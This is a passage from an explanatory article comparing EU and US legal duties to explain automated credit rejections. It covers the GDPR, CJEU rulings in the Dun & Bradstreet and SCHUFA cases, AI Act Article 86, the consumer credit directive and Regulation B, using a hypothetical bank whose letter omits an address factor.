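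6. For a disputed letter, test the stated reason first and then change every other feature in turn. For the rejected applicant, this takes three queries, and the one with the new address reveals what the letter left out.

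## What the law requires a lender to explain

The query that would expose the bank's omission is easy to run, but the bank has no reason to let the applicant run it. The law determines what the applicant can demand instead. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about automated decisions that significantly affect them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Two newer EU laws, the AI Act and a directive on consumer credit, add further rights.

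| Duty | Scope | What the lender must explain | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | one automated decision | which of the applicant's data it used, and how | data protection authority, courts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | one decision based on a high-risk AI system | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | the authority that enforces the AI Act |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | one assessment of creditworthiness | the assessment and the logic of the automated part | national authorities, courts |
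| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | one rejection | the specific principal reasons | federal agencies, courts |

All four duties call for a local explanation in terms of the applicant's own features. None of them entitles the applicant to know which past loans shaped the model. They also do not prescribe a method, so the bank may compute its reasons from the model's internals or from its outputs alone. The applicant receives a written explanation but no access to the model.

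### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found CK's credit standing insufficient. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good.

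An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least to justify why it could not. When CK sought to enforce the ruling, the administrative court in Vienna was unsure what the company had to hand over. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from CDBF, a Swiss banking-law centre, lists what the Vienna court thought CK should receive. The table applies that list to the rejected loan applicant.

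| Item on the Vienna court's list | What the rejected applicant would receive |
|---|---|
| the data behind each factor | income below €40,000, low debt, address outside area A |
| the formula | 20 + 30H + 10L + 20HL + 10A |
| the value given to each factor | 0 for income, 10 for debt, 0 for the address |
| the ranges within which different data get the same value | every income below €40,000 counts as 0 |
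| other people's scores under the same rule, from six months before to six months after | for example, 40 for someone with input 011 |

With this list, the applicant could work out both counterfactuals and use the other people's scores to check that the bank applied the formula it disclosed.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the GDPR goes that far. The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how, according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over only an algorithm is not enough, because it is not sufficiently concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different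 result, which is a counterfactual explanation. CDBF considers this a good method.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, not just a rule that gives the same decision for this applicant. The CJEU's remark about algorithms fits the bank less well, because a complex formula would overwhelm most customers but the bank's has five terms. An applicant would learn more from it than from most letters. The bank may still include the formula, as long as it also explains it.

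The suggestion about counterfactuals would still allow the bank to mention only the higher income. The duty to say which data the bank used is harder to evade. The bank used the address, so an answer that mentions only income is incomplete, even if it is true.

### Trade secrets

A company that claims trade secrecy for information such as the bank's formula must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the Vienna court's list. Austrian law had a provision that, as a rule, denied people access to information if disclosure would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision.

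This arrangement gives a neutral party the access that the applicant lacks, but it applies only when the bank claims secrecy. If the bank sends a short letter about income and makes no such claim, it doesn't have to submit anything unless the applicant complains. Secrecy is also a weak reason for leaving out the address altogether, because the bank can say that the address counted without revealing that it was worth ten points.

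Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association and told it to expect a high standard. A general description of how scoring works (a global explanation) would probably not be enough, and the answer had to address the individual customer's case (a local explanation). The authority said it would apply the ruling immediately and could fine companies that failed to answer customers properly or to cooperate with it.

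### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. This once seemed to leave a gap when a lender bought its scores from a credit agency. The agency could say that it had made no decision, and the lender could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed most of this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A consumer whose credit application had failed because of a SCHUFA score wanted to know the logic behind it, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The National Law Review explains that Article 22 also applies to an agency's score if the score in effect makes the person ineligible, even if another company sends the rejection. This is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet,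 although it had not itself refused CK the phone contract.

The GDPR is harder to apply when a loan officer seriously weighs the score against other information. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader on this point. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, so the right to an explanation still applies when a human signs off on the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

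It is doubtful whether the rejected applicant can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include credit assessment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new regulation does not amend it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date in August 2026 has not changed. Formally, Article 86 therefore already applies.

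However, Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part. The bank could therefore argue that no credit model will legally be high-risk before 2 December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that legislators who wanted to delay the right could have said so. The bank's argument seems somewhat stronger, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed in Annex III.

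A transitional rule also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the AI Act's new start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces its formula in November 2027 and then keeps the same design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give the cut-off for existing systems as 2 August 2026, which was the date before the amendment.

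The consumer credit directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, may therefore help the applicant sooner. It requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If an assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, put their own view to the lender and request a review of the decision. "Involves" is much broader than "based solely on", so the right also covers cases where a loan officer makes the final decision.

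### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain rejections since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. The requirements are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, summarised them in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022).

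A lender must give the specific principal reasons for a rejection in writing, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It may not simply refer to its internal standards or write that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The regulation includes sample forms that list common reasons, but ticking the closest box is not enough if the real reason is missing from the form. A bank that marked someone down for living outside a certain area could not tick "length of residence" instead.

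Lenders must disclose a real reason even when its connection with repaying a loan may not be obvious. The official interpretation of Regulation B gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. Under the interpretation, lenders also cannot leave out any principal reason. But a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it need not mention thresholds, points or changes that would have led to approval.

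If the lender used a score from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act may also require it to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the agency's score and do not replace the lender's own reasons for the rejection.

The 2022 circular applied these rules to complex models. It stated that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying it does not understand its own model. A footnote added that because post-hoc explanations approximate the model, the lender must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. This is close to Rudin's argument for readable models, although the circular did not require lenders to use them.

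The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. This removed a clear official statement that complexity is no excuse, but the duties the circular described remain because they come from the Act, Regulation B and its official interpretation. A lender could now argue more easily that an approximate explanation is good enough, but it would still have to reconcile that argument with the requirement to name the factors it actually scored.

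In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court held that a lender was too vague to satisfy the Act when it told a rejected applicant only that his credit references were insufficient. The Austrian ruling against Dun & Bradstreet is a more recent example involving an automated score. Both companies had said too little, so neither court had to decide whether a specific and plausible reason was the one the model had really used. That would be the issue if the bank's letter mentioned only income.

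US penalties are modest. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets an applicant sue for actual losses plus punitive damages of up to $10,000. In the earlier example, the bank saved an expected €900 by citing income instead of the address. Treating a dollar as equal to a euro, a $10,000 penalty would make it cheaper to cite the address only if the chance of detection exceeded 9%.

### Six letters for one rejection

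The table shows how six possible letters to the rejected applicant would probably fare under the GDPR and Regulation B. A court could judge some of them differently.

| The bank's letter | GDPR | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was below 40." | not enough | not enough |
| The complete formula, without comment | not enough | probably not enough, as it does not identify the main reasons |
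| "Your income was too low." | not enough, because the bank also used debt and the address | enough only if the address was not a principal reason |
| "Your income and your place of residence." | probably not enough, as it does not explain how they counted | probably enough |
| "With an income of at least €40,000, you would have received the loan." | follows the CJEU's suggestion but leaves out other data | enough only if the address was not a principal reason |
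| "We used your income, debt and address. Either a higher income or an address in area A would have led to approval." | probably enough | more than required |

Under either law, an applicant who received the letter mentioning only income would not learn from it that the address affected the decision. The bank could defend that letter only in the US, where the dispute would be over whether the address was a "principal" reason. The address is the only reason under one of the two comparisons in the official guidance, but the bank could choose the other, which compares the applicant with all applicants, and call the address a minor factor.

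The applicant has a good answer even then. Only two features lowered the score, and the official interpretation suggests that up to four reasons are useful to an applicant, so the bank could have included the address.

The two systems also differ in who receives an explanation. American lenders must send every rejected applicant the reasons, or at least a notice of how to get them. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles European applicants to more information, but only if they ask, so an applicant who doesn't ask may never learn anything about the address.

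The EU and the US also differ in what an applicant can contest. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can give their view and challenge the decision. The bank must then have somebody review it, but does not have to lend. In the US, the letter mainly helps people correct mistakes, such as a wrongly recorded income, or improve their finances before applying again. In both places, an applicant who believes the use of the address was unfair needs a separate law against discrimination.

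### Neutral criteria with unequal results

Suppose again that the applicant belongs to an ethnic minority whose members mostly live outside area A. If the eight inputs are equally common, the bank approves 75% of people in area A and 50% of those outside it. The bank's formula does not include ethnicity, so the applicant would have to show that a neutral criterion has unequal results.

Regulation B used to provide for disparate-impact claims under what was called the "effects test". Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the test prohibited practices that looked neutral but harmed some groups disproportionately. A lender could defend a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could meet equally well. The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule states that the Equal Credit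 Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The agency had already stopped using the test in its supervision and enforcement, and looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that this is the first time in almost 50 years that the agency responsible has taken this position. The CFPB adopted the proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Opponents have challenged the rule in court, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether judges will accept the agency's reading of the Act. Until they decide, an applicant could still bring such a claim privately, but would not have the regulation's support and would be unlikely to get the agency's help.

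Under the new rule, lenders must still give reasons, but those reasons are less useful to applicants. An applicant whose rejection letter listed their address as a reason could once have considered a claim based on approval rates. Now they may need evidence that the bank chose the criterion because of who lives where, such as an internal email, which a rejection letter won't contain. Disclosing the use of an address is also less risky for the bank now, so American rejection letters might become more candid.

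The effects test mattered most in cases that no explanation can expose. In the six-input town, the bank could switch to the rule "approve high incomes" without changing any decision. A letter giving income as the only reason would then be true and complete under both American and European law. Only comparing approval rates would reveal the difference between the two areas, and the effects test made that comparison legally relevant.

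The EU's Racial Equality Directive still prohibits indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin in access to services, unless the criterion that causes it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The bank would have to show that its use of addresses, or its income threshold, met that standard. An applicant in the EU who learns that the bank used addresses therefore has a much clearer use for the information.

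### Discipline or paperwork

Supporters expect these duties to change lenders' behaviour before anyone is rejected. The CFPB's circular quotes a federal appeals court, which reasoned in 2004 that creditors who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. The US Senate committee that prepared the requirement also expected it to educate consumers, help them correct errors and improve competition between lenders. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, similarly argues that Article 86 would make companies hesitate to use unfair criteria that they might have to disclose.

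The argument is plausible because honest letters would give the bank a reason to drop the address from its formula, but only if the bank expects the address to appear in them. Regulation B gives the bank some freedom to leave the address out as a minor factor. The GDPR gives it less freedom because the bank must say which data it used, but only to people who ask.

BEUC warns that without official guidelines the right in Article 86 could become "purely formal", leaving people unable to recognise a violation. It wants lenders to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a contribution that is also sceptical of Article 86, because the article is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. BEUC also notes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides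 an explanation.

An explanation of one decision can identify the features behind a rejection, but these don't show whether the lender used biased data or properly validated its system, as BEUC suggests the information could. Somebody would have to examine the loan records or compare many decisions to find bias in the data, and evidence of validation would have to come from the lender's test reports. A longer letter to the applicant would not replace such documents, but guidelines could require lenders to disclose them to an authority.

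CK's case supports both views. The CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) records that the Vienna court referred its questions on 11 February 2022, so this stage alone took three years, in a dispute about €10 a month. Lenders can assume that hardly anyone will go that far. But CK did, and the case produced a ruling that applies throughout the EU and led an authority to warn a whole industry about fines.

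The rejected applicant can make a selective answer riskier for the bank by asking precise questions. If the applicant only asks for reasons, the bank will probably reply with the sentence about income. In the EU, the applicant can ask whether the bank used their address, and whether the same application from area A would have succeeded. The bank must answer the first question, because it has to say which personal data it used. It may try to avoid the second, but answering "no" would be a false statement rather than an omission, and an authority could disprove it with one query.
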